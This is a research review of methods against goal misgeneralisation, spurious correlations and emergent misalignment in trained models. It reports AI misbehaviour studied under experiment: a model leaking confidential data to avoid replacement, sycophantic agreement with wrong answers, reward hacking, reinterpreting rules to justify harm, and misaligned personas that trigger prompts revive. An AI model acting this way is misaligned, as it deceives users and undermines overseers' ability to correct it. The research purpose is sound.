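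If all values of *s* in this range are equally likely, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it. The reward therefore gives a model that doesn't know *s* no incentive to check the sum rather than always agree. (This ignores a small bonus for randomness that Harris and colleagues added to the reward.) As one would expect from such a reward, the rate of false agreement barely changed, from 47.4% before training to an average of 47.9% afterwards. The model was already strongly inclined to agree before training, so optimisation did not cause the gap between truth and approval here.

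Harris and colleagues then stated in each training prompt how suggestible the evaluator was, so the model could learn that correcting the user earned more reward when *s* was below 1. They tested the model with a label describing an evaluator who could not be swayed, which was stricter than any label in training. False agreement fell to an average of 21.6%, compared with 47.6% when the training labels were shuffled. Six of the nine runs learned to use the label, but the other three kept agreeing. The method also depends on accurate descriptions of the evaluator's weaknesses. Harris and colleagues could supply them because they had designed the reward, but developers who rely on human judgement may not know where it goes wrong.

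## Settling the choice with data that separates the features

Designers who know which feature they want and can label examples correctly can add training examples in which the features disagree. If they want an agent trained on red crosses to respond to shape rather than color, they could add a rewarded black cross and an unrewarded red ring. But such examples may be a tiny part of a large dataset, or there may be no labeled ones.

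### When separating cases are too rare

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out when separating data is too rare to settle the choice in reinforcement learning. They treat a game as a collection of *levels*, such as mazes with different walls and cheese positions. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, as in a maze with the cheese in its usual corner. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than a set amount *C* short of the best possible reward for the intended goal.

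Let *α* be the share of distinguishing levels in training and *β* their share in deployment. Training seldom finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that the policy's average reward is within *ε* of the best, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. They prove that if *α* ≤ *ε*, training could return a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls short of the intended goal by more than *βC* on average.

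Suppose *α* is 0.5% and *ε* is 1%. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets the full reward in 99.5% of the training levels. Even if it gets nothing in the rest, its average reward is 0.005 below the best possible, which is within the margin of 0.01, so training can stop. If every level in deployment is distinguishing and *C* is 0.8, the same mouse loses more than 0.8 per level.

The theorem shows that training could return this policy, but inductive bias might favour the intended goal anyway. A larger *α* doesn't guarantee the intended goal. If 2% of training levels are distinguishing but running to the corner loses only 0.3 reward in each, the average loss is 0.006, which is still within the margin. The total reward the proxy loses on distinguishing levels matters, as well as how many there are.

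### Training against an adversary

An agent's *regret* in a level is the reward it misses there:

*G*(*π*; *θ*) = max<sub>*π*′</sub> *V*(*π*′; *θ*) − *V*(*π*; *θ*),

where *π* is the agent's policy, *θ* is the level, and *V* is the expected reward. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. It works like a contest in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent currently falls furthest short, and the agent then trains on them. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese somewhere else, so the distinguishing levels stop being rare.

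Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within *ε* of the minimax optimum is also within *ε* of the best average reward in deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within *ε* of that minimum has regret of at most *ε* in every level, however rare the level was in training. The guarantee is weaker for agents that see only part of a level.

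The adversary has to look for high regret rather than low reward. An adversary that looked for low reward would keep choosing any mazes with no route to the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. The mouse's regret in such a maze is zero because no policy could do better.

A real adversary can't check every level, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical versions. *Prioritised level replay* stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. *ACCEL* also makes small random changes to the stored levels. Both calculate regret from an estimate of the best possible reward in each level. One estimator uses the highest reward the agent has ever obtained there, and another computes the true maximum, which is possible only because the games are simple.

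The researchers compared these methods with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
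| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the corner game, every regret-based method taught the mouse to pursue the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with the exact maximum did well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. These thresholds depend on the game and the length of training, as the coin game suggests, where 2% was enough.

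The regret-based methods sometimes failed because the adversary rarely or never found a distinguishing level, so it had little to repeat. ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even when ordinary level generation produced no distinguishing levels, but only if its random changes could create some. In that case, the designers indirectly supplied the distinguishing levels by choosing which changes to allow.

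The other failure came from the regret estimates. In the keys game, the distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests, so an agent was unlikely to get a high reward on them by chance. The estimator used the highest reward the agent had obtained in place of the true maximum, which was higher, so the estimated regret was small. ACCEL with this estimator did worse than ordinary training.

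The method also assumes that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in unusual situations, and that an adversary could make such errors worse. If a faulty sensor rewards the mouse for reaching an empty corner, a mouse that goes to the cheese has high regret under that reward, so the adversary will keep choosing such levels until the mouse goes to the corner. An evaluator who approves false answers creates the same problem. Minimax regret can correct an agent that neglects rare cases, but it can't be used to check whether the designers scored those cases correctly.

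### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Classifiers can train against a similar adversary if someone has labelled both features in every example. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min<sub>*w*</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> *L*<sub>*g*</sub>(*w*),

where *w* stands for the network's weights and *L*<sub>*g*</sub> is the average loss on group *g*. The procedure gives each group an importance *q*<sub>*g*</sub>. At each step it multiplies *q*<sub>*g*</sub> by *e*<sup>*ηL*<sub>*g*</sub></sup>, where *η* is a step size, and rescales the importances to add up to 1. It then takes an ordinary gradient step in which each group counts in proportion to its importance. Suppose four groups start at 25% each, three have a loss of 0.1, and waterbirds on land have a loss of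 2. With *η* = 0.5, the importance of waterbirds on land rises to 46% in one step.

Group DRO helps much less when the network is large enough to memorise its training data, because the network can then bring the loss of every group to nearly zero, and the worst group no longer stands out. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with regularisation that kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, using either a strong penalty on large weights or only a few passes through the data. The table gives accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group.

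| Setting | Ordinary training: training images | Ordinary training: test images | Group DRO: training images | Group DRO: test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to convergence | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

On the CelebA hair-colour task, Group DRO and ordinary training with the usual settings both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Early stopping, a form of regularisation, raised Group DRO's score to 88.3% but lowered ordinary training's to 25.0%. When regularisation keeps a network from fitting every example, ordinary training fits the small groups worst because they contribute little to the average loss.

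Even a regularised network generalises less well from a group of 56 images than from one of 3,498. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding a term proportional to 1/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of examples in the group. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. With tuned settings, this reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO. It did not help on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. Worst-group accuracy there was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with Group DRO. Equal sampling fixes the weights in advance, so it cannot give more weight to groups that are harder to fit.

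Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which can be expensive. To find out whether a classifier of abusive comments relies on mentions of religion or race, for example, someone has to mark every such mention. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoided most of this work by letting a first model find the exceptions. They trained it only briefly, so that it learned the easy proxy and little else, and collected the set *E* of training examples it got wrong. They then trained a new model to minimise

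*λ* Σ<sub>*E*</sub> loss + Σ<sub>not *E*</sub> loss,

where *λ* is greater than 1. If *E* contained exactly the 240 mismatched images in Waterbirds and *λ* were 20, those images would count as much as 4,800 ordinary ones, slightly more than the 4,555 matched images. The first model must stop early because a fully trained one would make almost no errors on its training data, which would leave *E* almost empty.

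Across four image and text tasks, this procedure improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points, about 75% of the improvement that Group DRO achieved. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. A model that has learned the proxy is therefore quite good at finding the examples that contradict it. But a first model also gets mislabelled examples wrong, and the procedure can't distinguish those from genuine exceptions, so it could give a labeller's mistakes much more influence than they had in the original data.

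Liu and colleagues still used group labels on a small validation set to choose *λ* and the stopping point. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) reports that choosing these settings by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. So designers still have to know which proxy worries them, even if they don't have to label it throughout the training data.

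Neither approach helps when the two features coincide in every training example. The mismatched groups are empty, so Group DRO has no loss to reduce there. A first model that follows the proxy gets every training example right, so Just Train Twice becomes ordinary training. Lee and colleagues tested both methods on images that pair a digit with a vehicle, and found that they did no better than guessing when the two always coincided.

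### Looking for a relation that stays the same

Designers sometimes know where each example came from but not what the proxy is. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to use that information. In their illustration, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand in green pastures, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies between countries, while the link between cows and their shape presumably does not. The standard practice of mixing all the photographs together discards the evidence for this difference.

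They also give a numerical example. A cause *X*<sub>1</sub> with variance *σ*² influences an outcome *Y*, which in turn influences an effect *X*<sub>2</sub>:

*Y* = *X*<sub>1</sub> + noise of variance *σ*²,

*X*<sub>2</sub> = *Y* + noise of variance 1.

A linear model that predicts *Y* from both inputs does best with weights of 1/(*σ*² + 1) on *X*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*²/(*σ*² + 1) on *X*<sub>2</sub>. These weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment where *σ*² is 10, and about 0.05 and 0.95 where *σ*² is 20, so a model trained on both environments will rely almost entirely on the effect, *X*<sub>2</sub>. But in a new environment where *σ*² is 0.1, the best weights are about 0.91 and 0.09. For a model that uses only *X*<sub>1</sub>, the best weight is 1 in every environment.

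Minimising the worst loss over the two training environments would not find this rule, because relying on *X*<sub>2</sub> works well in both. Group DRO avoids the problem on Waterbirds only because someone has defined a group where the proxy fails. *Invariant risk minimisation* instead looks for a representation of the input on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment at once. Solving that problem exactly is very hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed an approximation called IRMv1, which minimises

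Σ<sub>*e*</sub> [ *R*<sub>*e*</sub>(*Φ*) + *λ* (d*R*<sub>*e*</sub>(*vΦ*)/d*v* at *v* = 1)² ].

Here *R*<sub>*e*</sub> is the error in environment *e*, *Φ* is the model's output, *v* is a number that multiplies the output, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If scaling the output up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative there is not zero, and this adds to the penalty. A model that uses only *X*<sub>2</sub> would need a weight of 0.952 in one training environment and 0.976 in the other, so no nonzero weight removes the penalty in both.

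The method works only if the proxy is more reliable in some environments than in others. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand in every country, the background would predict the animal perfectly, and a rule based on background would pass the test as easily as one based on shape, no matter how many countries the data covered.

Variation between environments isn't always enough either. Arjovsky and colleagues' main guarantee, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarises it, applies to linear models trained on sufficiently diverse environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) showed that the practical form of their method can miss the stable relation even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training. This form is also sensitive to chance variation in small samples.

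*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports how much the result depends on the optimiser. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) on two versions of a coloured-digit task. The oracle is a reference model whose performance hardly changes between training and test.

| Method | Version A: training | Version A: test | Version B: training | Version B: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
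| Ordinary training | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, penalty method | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian method | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Oracle | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A model that gives each of two classes a probability of 50% for every image has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The penalty method therefore seems to have produced a model that ignored its input. Such a model satisfies the invariance condition perfectly, because scaling an output of zero changes nothing. It also has a lower test loss than the model from ordinary training, so an improvement over ordinary training doesn't show that a method has found the intended feature.

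*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which models restricted to causal features, or trained for invariance, often failed to outperform ordinary training. One possible reason, which Salaudeen and colleagues put forward in a 2025 paper that Zuo and Wang also cite, is that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because the proxy still works in their test data. Bell and colleagues found in 2024 that benchmarks for spurious correlations often disagree about which method is best, and suggested using the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues did slightly better than Group DRO in 2022 with a simpler method, retraining the last layer. No method is a safe default, and someone choosing one would learn more from a few labelled cases of their own in which the features separate than from a published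 ranking.

### When every labelled example fits both features

Lee and colleagues describe chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain and then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. If every labelled patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, reweighting could not help. A hospital might still have plenty of new, unlabelled X-rays, including some that show a collapsed lung and no drain.

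Diversify and Disambiguate, or DivDis, uses such unlabelled images. It trains one network with several *heads*, each a separate final classifier on top of shared layers. Every head has to fit the labelled data, but the heads also have to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled data. The loss is

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *λ*<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *I*(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>, *f*<sub>*j*</sub>) + *λ*<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *D*(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>, *p*).

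*L* is the usual loss of head *f*<sub>*i*</sub> on the labelled data. *I* is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. *D* measures how far the overall mix of a head's answers, *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, is from an expected mix, *p*.

The four rules for the red-cross agent show why the loss has this form. Suppose the unlabelled data contains equal numbers of red crosses, black crosses, red rings and black rings. If both heads follow colour, their mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. It would be just as high if one head always gave the opposite of the other's answer, so rewarding disagreement alone could produce two heads that depend on the same feature. Among pairs of the four rules, the mutual information is zero only when one head follows colour and the other follows shape.

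A head could also fit the labelled data and be independent of the other head by giving the same answer to every unlabelled object. The last term discourages this. If the expected mix is half "go" and half "ignore", the term also penalises "A and B", which answers "go" for a quarter of the objects, and "A or B", which does so for three quarters.

Training then leaves several heads that fit the labelled data equally well. To choose one, DivDis selects the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, has a person label a few, and keeps the head that classifies the most of these correctly. A label for a black cross settles the choice between colour and shape, but a label for another red cross doesn't help because the heads already agree on it.

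Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds without any mismatched training images. DivDis with two heads reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Choosing the better of two separately trained networks gave only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned much the same criterion. On the images that pair a digit with a vehicle, DivDis scored over 75%, where guessing gives 50%. With four labelled examples from the target data, it also did better than two methods that used 128, including last-layer retraining. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a suitable head to choose rather than from the labels.

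DivDis is also easier to tune without group labels. On the standard Waterbirds data, it reached 81.0% when the settings were chosen by average accuracy, compared with 62.5% for Just Train Twice. On CelebA, it reached only 55.0% with or without group labels for tuning, while Just Train Twice reached 81.1% with them. This may be because hair colour and gender are still related in the CelebA target data, where few men are blond. If one head followed hair colour and the other followed gender, their predictions would not be independent, so the loss would push the heads away from this intended split.

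The unlabelled data must therefore contain enough cases where the features separate, though nobody has to identify those cases in advance. More heads may be necessary if many features coincide. In a simple two-dimensional problem, 20 heads together covered the range of straight boundaries that fit the data, but a large dataset could allow far more rules.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could sometimes choose a head without new labels by looking at heat maps of the pixels each head uses. In one example, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments give reason to distrust such maps. A few labels take little effort to collect, and they test the criterion directly.

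### Asking an expert during deployment

If the features first separate in deployment, there may be no unlabelled cases to prepare with. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that minimax regret may not help when every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing. They point to Trinh and colleagues (2024), who study agents that try to detect unfamiliar situations and can then ask an expert for the best action, at a cost.

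Suppose pursuing the wrong goal loses 10 points and asking a question loses 1. Asking is worthwhile if the agent has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. But an agent that has learned only the proxy may estimate a low chance of being wrong even when it is pursuing the wrong goal. The coin-game agents' estimates of future reward hardly changed when a coin was visible, so they might not detect that a coin was in an unusual place. An agent that asked only when its own estimates became uncertain could run past the coin without asking.

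Several heads trained to disagree might provide a better signal of when to ask an expert for help. If stopping at the coin is best under one candidate goal and running on is best under another, that disagreement is a reason to ask. Neither group of researchers tested this combination of the two methods. It would still depend on an expert who knows the right answer, so it can't resolve cases where the evaluator is mistaken.

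### Proxies that are worth keeping

All these methods are meant to stop a model from relying on a proxy, but a proxy, such as the ink marks around a skin lesion, may contain useful information. Zuo and Wang argue that this is common when the model's inputs don't include everything that causes the outcome.

In their main example, an outcome depends on a known cause *C*<sub>2</sub> and a hidden cause *C*<sub>1</sub>. A measurement *X* does not affect the outcome but partly reflects the hidden cause:

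*Y* = *C*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub> + noise,

*X* = *C*<sub>1</sub> − *C*<sub>2</sub> + noise.

A hidden physiological state and a laboratory test would have roughly this relation. Both causes and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The best prediction from the known cause alone is *C*<sub>2</sub>, with a mean squared error of 2. Adding the measurement *X* changes the best prediction to (3*C*<sub>2</sub> + *X*)/2 and lowers the error to 1.5. A method that accepts only causes would discard *X* and predict less accurately.

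If a laboratory's new equipment adds noise of variance *d*² to the measurement, the error of the model that uses *X* rises by *d*²/4. The proxy then improves predictions when *d*² is below 2 and worsens them when it is above 2, so no fixed choice of inputs is best in both cases.

Zuo and Wang's method therefore chooses the inputs separately for each environment. It fits one predictor for each candidate set of inputs, using all the training data. It then learns from the training environments how to tell which predictor will do best from statistics of the inputs, such as variances and correlations. In a new environment, it computes the same statistics from unlabelled data and picks a predictor or averages several. It can learn when to drop a proxy only if the proxy became unreliable in some of the training environments.

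The gains on real data were modest. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals from four weather variables, treating each day as a separate environment. Their method had an error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary regression on all four variables. A method that accepts only relations that hold on every day found none, so it used no weather information and had an error of 47.44. Letting every weight vary with the day's statistics gave the lowest error, 30.37. When they predicted income from census data, the error was 0.6165 with ordinary regression and 0.6140 with their method.

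This objection applies mostly to predictions, where the designers want accuracy and don't care how a model achieves it. An agent can use a proxy as evidence without adopting it as a goal. A mouse that has usually found cheese in the corner should look there first, as long as it changes course when it sees the cheese elsewhere. Removing all information about the corner would slow the mouse down without improving its goal.

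Unlabelled data can't always show whether a proxy is still reliable. Suppose the variance of the hidden cause *C*<sub>1</sub> increases by 8 in one new environment, while in another the measurement *X* gains noise of the same variance. The inputs *C*<sub>2</sub> and *X* have the same distribution in both. The model that uses the measurement has an error of 3.5 in both environments, while the model that uses only the known cause has an error of 10 in the first and 2 in the second. As Zuo and Wang point out, no rule based on the unlabelled inputs can pick the better model in both cases. That would require information the inputs lack, such as whether the laboratory has changed its equipment.

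## Settling the choice with prompts and explanatory documents

The methods in the previous section need at least a few cases in which the features separate, even if nobody has labelled them. Developers of language models can instead keep the ambiguous examples and add text about one of the features, because their models can use written descriptions. The text can be an instruction inside each training example or a set of documents that the model trains on beforehand.

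### Asking for the unwanted trait

In Tan and colleagues' maths data, every answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose the developers want the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. With *inoculation prompting*, they add a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) such as "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, leaving the answers unchanged. They then fine-tune as usual and remove the instruction when they deploy the model.

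Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained this way on 100 general prompts unrelated to maths. The model trained with the Spanish instruction almost never answered in Spanish but often used capitals. A model trained with "You always capitalize your responses" often answered in Spanish but rarely used capitals, so the one added sentence determined which trait each model kept.

The two traits did not separate as cleanly in GPT-4.1 as this suggests, because the Spanish instruction also reduced the model's use of capitals. Tan and colleagues don't know why. They report that this did not happen in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model, but their figures for that model depend on the prompt used in the test. The table shows how often Qwen's answers had exactly one of the two traits.

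| Instruction during training | Plain test prompt: English in capitals | Plain test prompt: Spanish without capitals | Prompt that also asks for brevity: English in capitals | Prompt that also asks for brevity: Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

Inoculating against capitals worked almost perfectly under both test prompts. Inoculating against Spanish gave the intended result, capitals without Spanish, in three quarters of answers under one prompt and about a third under the other. Almost all the other answers had both traits or neither, so these figures don't show whether the capitals disappeared or the Spanish came back.

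Tan and colleagues also trained a model on data where half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. This requires knowing which examples have the unwanted trait, unlike the first version, where every example gets the same instruction.

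Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently, applied it to a spurious correlation like the ones in image classifiers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience had a score of 3 or 4. Their inoculation prompts told the model to rely on this link. On test reviews where the link was reversed, the best of six prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. The training prompts also contained tags that marked the concept, which made the correlation unusually easy to learn.

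### Why an expected trait leaves less to learn

Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction works by making the trait unsurprising. Fine-tuning changes a model in proportion to its error, and the error on a word is one minus the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model gives a Spanish opening a probability of 1% after an English maths question, and 98% once an instruction asks for Spanish. The error falls from 0.99 to 0.02, so training pushes the model toward Spanish about fifty times less strongly. The capital letters are as surprising as before, so the model still has to learn them. This is much like blocking in animal conditioning.

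The two-feature linear model shows what happens when an instruction only partly produces the trait. Suppose a score for Spanish has to reach 1 on every training example. One feature, with strength 1, is present in all conversations, and the instruction is a second feature with strength 2. Gradient descent makes up any shortfall in the score through both features, with the instruction contributing four times as much as the first feature.

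| Instruction during training | Score before training | Added to all conversations | Added to the instruction | Later score without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Meaningless to the model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Partly followed | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Fully followed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the model already follows an instruction, it has little left to learn. But in this example even a meaningless instruction helps, because it appears whenever the trait does and the model can associate the two. Riché and Warncke argued in 2026 that some of the benefit of inoculation comes from this kind of conditioning on any fixed prompt.

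The experiments suggest that meaning matters more. When Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented broad misalignment. A very similar instruction without that mention did not, nor did a meaningless string. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that instructions which elicit a trait more strongly inoculate better, as one would expect from the last three rows of the table.

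Tan and colleagues tested the role of meaning more directly by first teaching a model what two names meant. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German when the system prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when it was called Bob. They then fine-tuned the model on German answers. After fine-tuning with a neutral prompt, the model answered in German even as Bob. After fine-tuning with the Alice prompt, it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the Alice prompt did not keep the German from spreading. The prompt therefore worked only because the model had already learned to associate Alice with German. A similar experiment with Spanish and capital letters gave less consistent results, because one of the two invented names worked much less well than a plain instruction.

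One result doesn't fit an explanation based on meaning. Models can pick up a preference for owls from lists of numbers written by another model that was told to love owls. In Tan and colleagues' version, this raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. An instruction to love owls prevented the increase, and so did an instruction to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude towards owls.

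The method also reduces emergent misalignment. A system prompt describing the assistant as malicious substantially lowered misalignment after training on insecure code, on *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and on unpopular tastes. The models still learned to write insecure code and express the unpopular tastes, because the prompt described only malice. The wording had a surprisingly large effect. Prompts containing the word "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, but one that only called the model evil was much less effective.

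Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic used the technique in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Documents that give a reason

Inoculation prompting stops a model from generalising a trait. Developers may instead want a model to generalise a trait broadly, but for a particular reason. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control that reason. (A different group from Chloe Li's did the work on the distance between prompts described earlier.) A *model spec* is a document that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning. In model spec midtraining, the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec before it trains on examples of the behaviour.

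Li and colleagues' main demonstration used chats that expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These chats were ambiguous because someone with these preferences might value affordable things, or American things, or might simply have these tastes in cheese. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for America. They midtrained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats.

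The copies generalised differently. The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in areas the cheese data didn't cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The copy with the America documents agreed more often with pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning data was identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the documents were enough by themselves. They took models trained on the documents and trained them further on general instruction data with no cheese preferences. These models showed the intended values less often than models trained on both the documents and the cheese chats, so the chats contributed something, perhaps by getting the model to act on a value it had only read about. But because both specs explicitly linked the cheese preferences to a value, the experiment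 doesn't show whether documents that praised affordability without mentioning cheese would have worked as well.

### From cheese to company email

Li and colleagues then tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent reads in its messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this through harmful actions, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations in which the assistant behaved well, with no situations like this one. The documents explained, among other things, how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a good end may not justify harmful means.

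| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5-32B. They made a smaller difference to Qwen3-32B, where fine-tuning with written reasoning had already removed most of the harmful behaviour. This is a less pure test of ambiguity than the cheese experiment, because the documents discussed self-preservation directly. They gave the model information about the behaviour being tested as well as a reason for the behaviour in the conversations.

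Li and colleagues tested whether the advantage would last by varying the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Midtraining helped at every size, and midtrained models needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to do equally well. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost the same near-zero rate without the documents. This comparison used one random seed, and the test was too easy to separate the methods at such low rates. For this model, the documents may mainly have reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed.

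That convergence should depend on what the fine-tuning data contains. Written reasoning can contain some of the same principles as the documents, so more of it can replace them. But more cheese preferences would never be evidence for affordability over American origin.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a spec with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons behind them, and one added more detailed subrules of about the same total length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but they differed more in how often a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this error was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3-32B, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. A stated reason excludes some of the many purposes that a bare rule is compatible with.

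### Removed, or only made conditional

A model that rarely shows a trait under ordinary prompts may not have learned it, or may have learned to show it only in certain contexts. In the linear example, an instruction that the model partly follows still gains 0.32 during training, and that gain remains in the model after deployment. Dubiński and colleagues use the term *conditional misalignment* for misaligned behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains certain cues.

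Eight GPT-4.1 models were trained on insecure code with an instruction that described the assistant as malicious. Without a system prompt, these models behaved well. Unsurprisingly, they became misaligned when given the training instruction again. Several harmless system prompts also made them misaligned, but did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code. The highest rates of misalignment were around 31%.

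Dubiński and colleagues found a more extreme case when they applied inoculation to a dataset from Betley and colleagues' work on weird generalization. The dataset mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 distinctively formatted answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked for a name in that format, models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation largely prevented this in nine of ten training runs. But when the researchers gave those nine models the training instruction again, the rate rose to nearly 100%.

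Some prompts with the opposite meaning to the instruction also revived the persona. Depending on the random seed, the same prompt could produce the persona 90% of the time in one model and never in another. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, every run suppressed the persona, and only prompts very close to that instruction brought it back. Developers therefore can't infer from one successful inoculation prompt how another will behave.

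Other remedies share this weakness with inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also diluted insecure code with helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the prompt resembled a coding task, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations *after* the insecure code worked better, with a misalignment rate of 0.41% under the coding prompt, though this was still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

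Their recipe experiment shows why harmless data can have this effect. In one version, a fifth of the recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and these were always the fish recipes. The trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but between 1.4% and 8.7% of its answers were misaligned on three questions with a seafood, fishing or maritime theme. The harmless recipes were separating cases of a sort, because they trained the model not to poison recipes in general but were consistent with it behaving differently on anything to do with the sea.

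### What reduces the conditional trait, and what predicts its return

If an instruction fully explains the training answers, the model should have nothing more to learn to associate with it. Having the model write its own training answers while following the instruction can bring training closer to this, because the model would already have given those answers. Dubiński and colleagues did this with trivia questions and deliberately wrong answers. Under the original instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any observed effect. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B. In another experiment with these two models, conditional misalignment increased as the training answers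 became less probable for the model.

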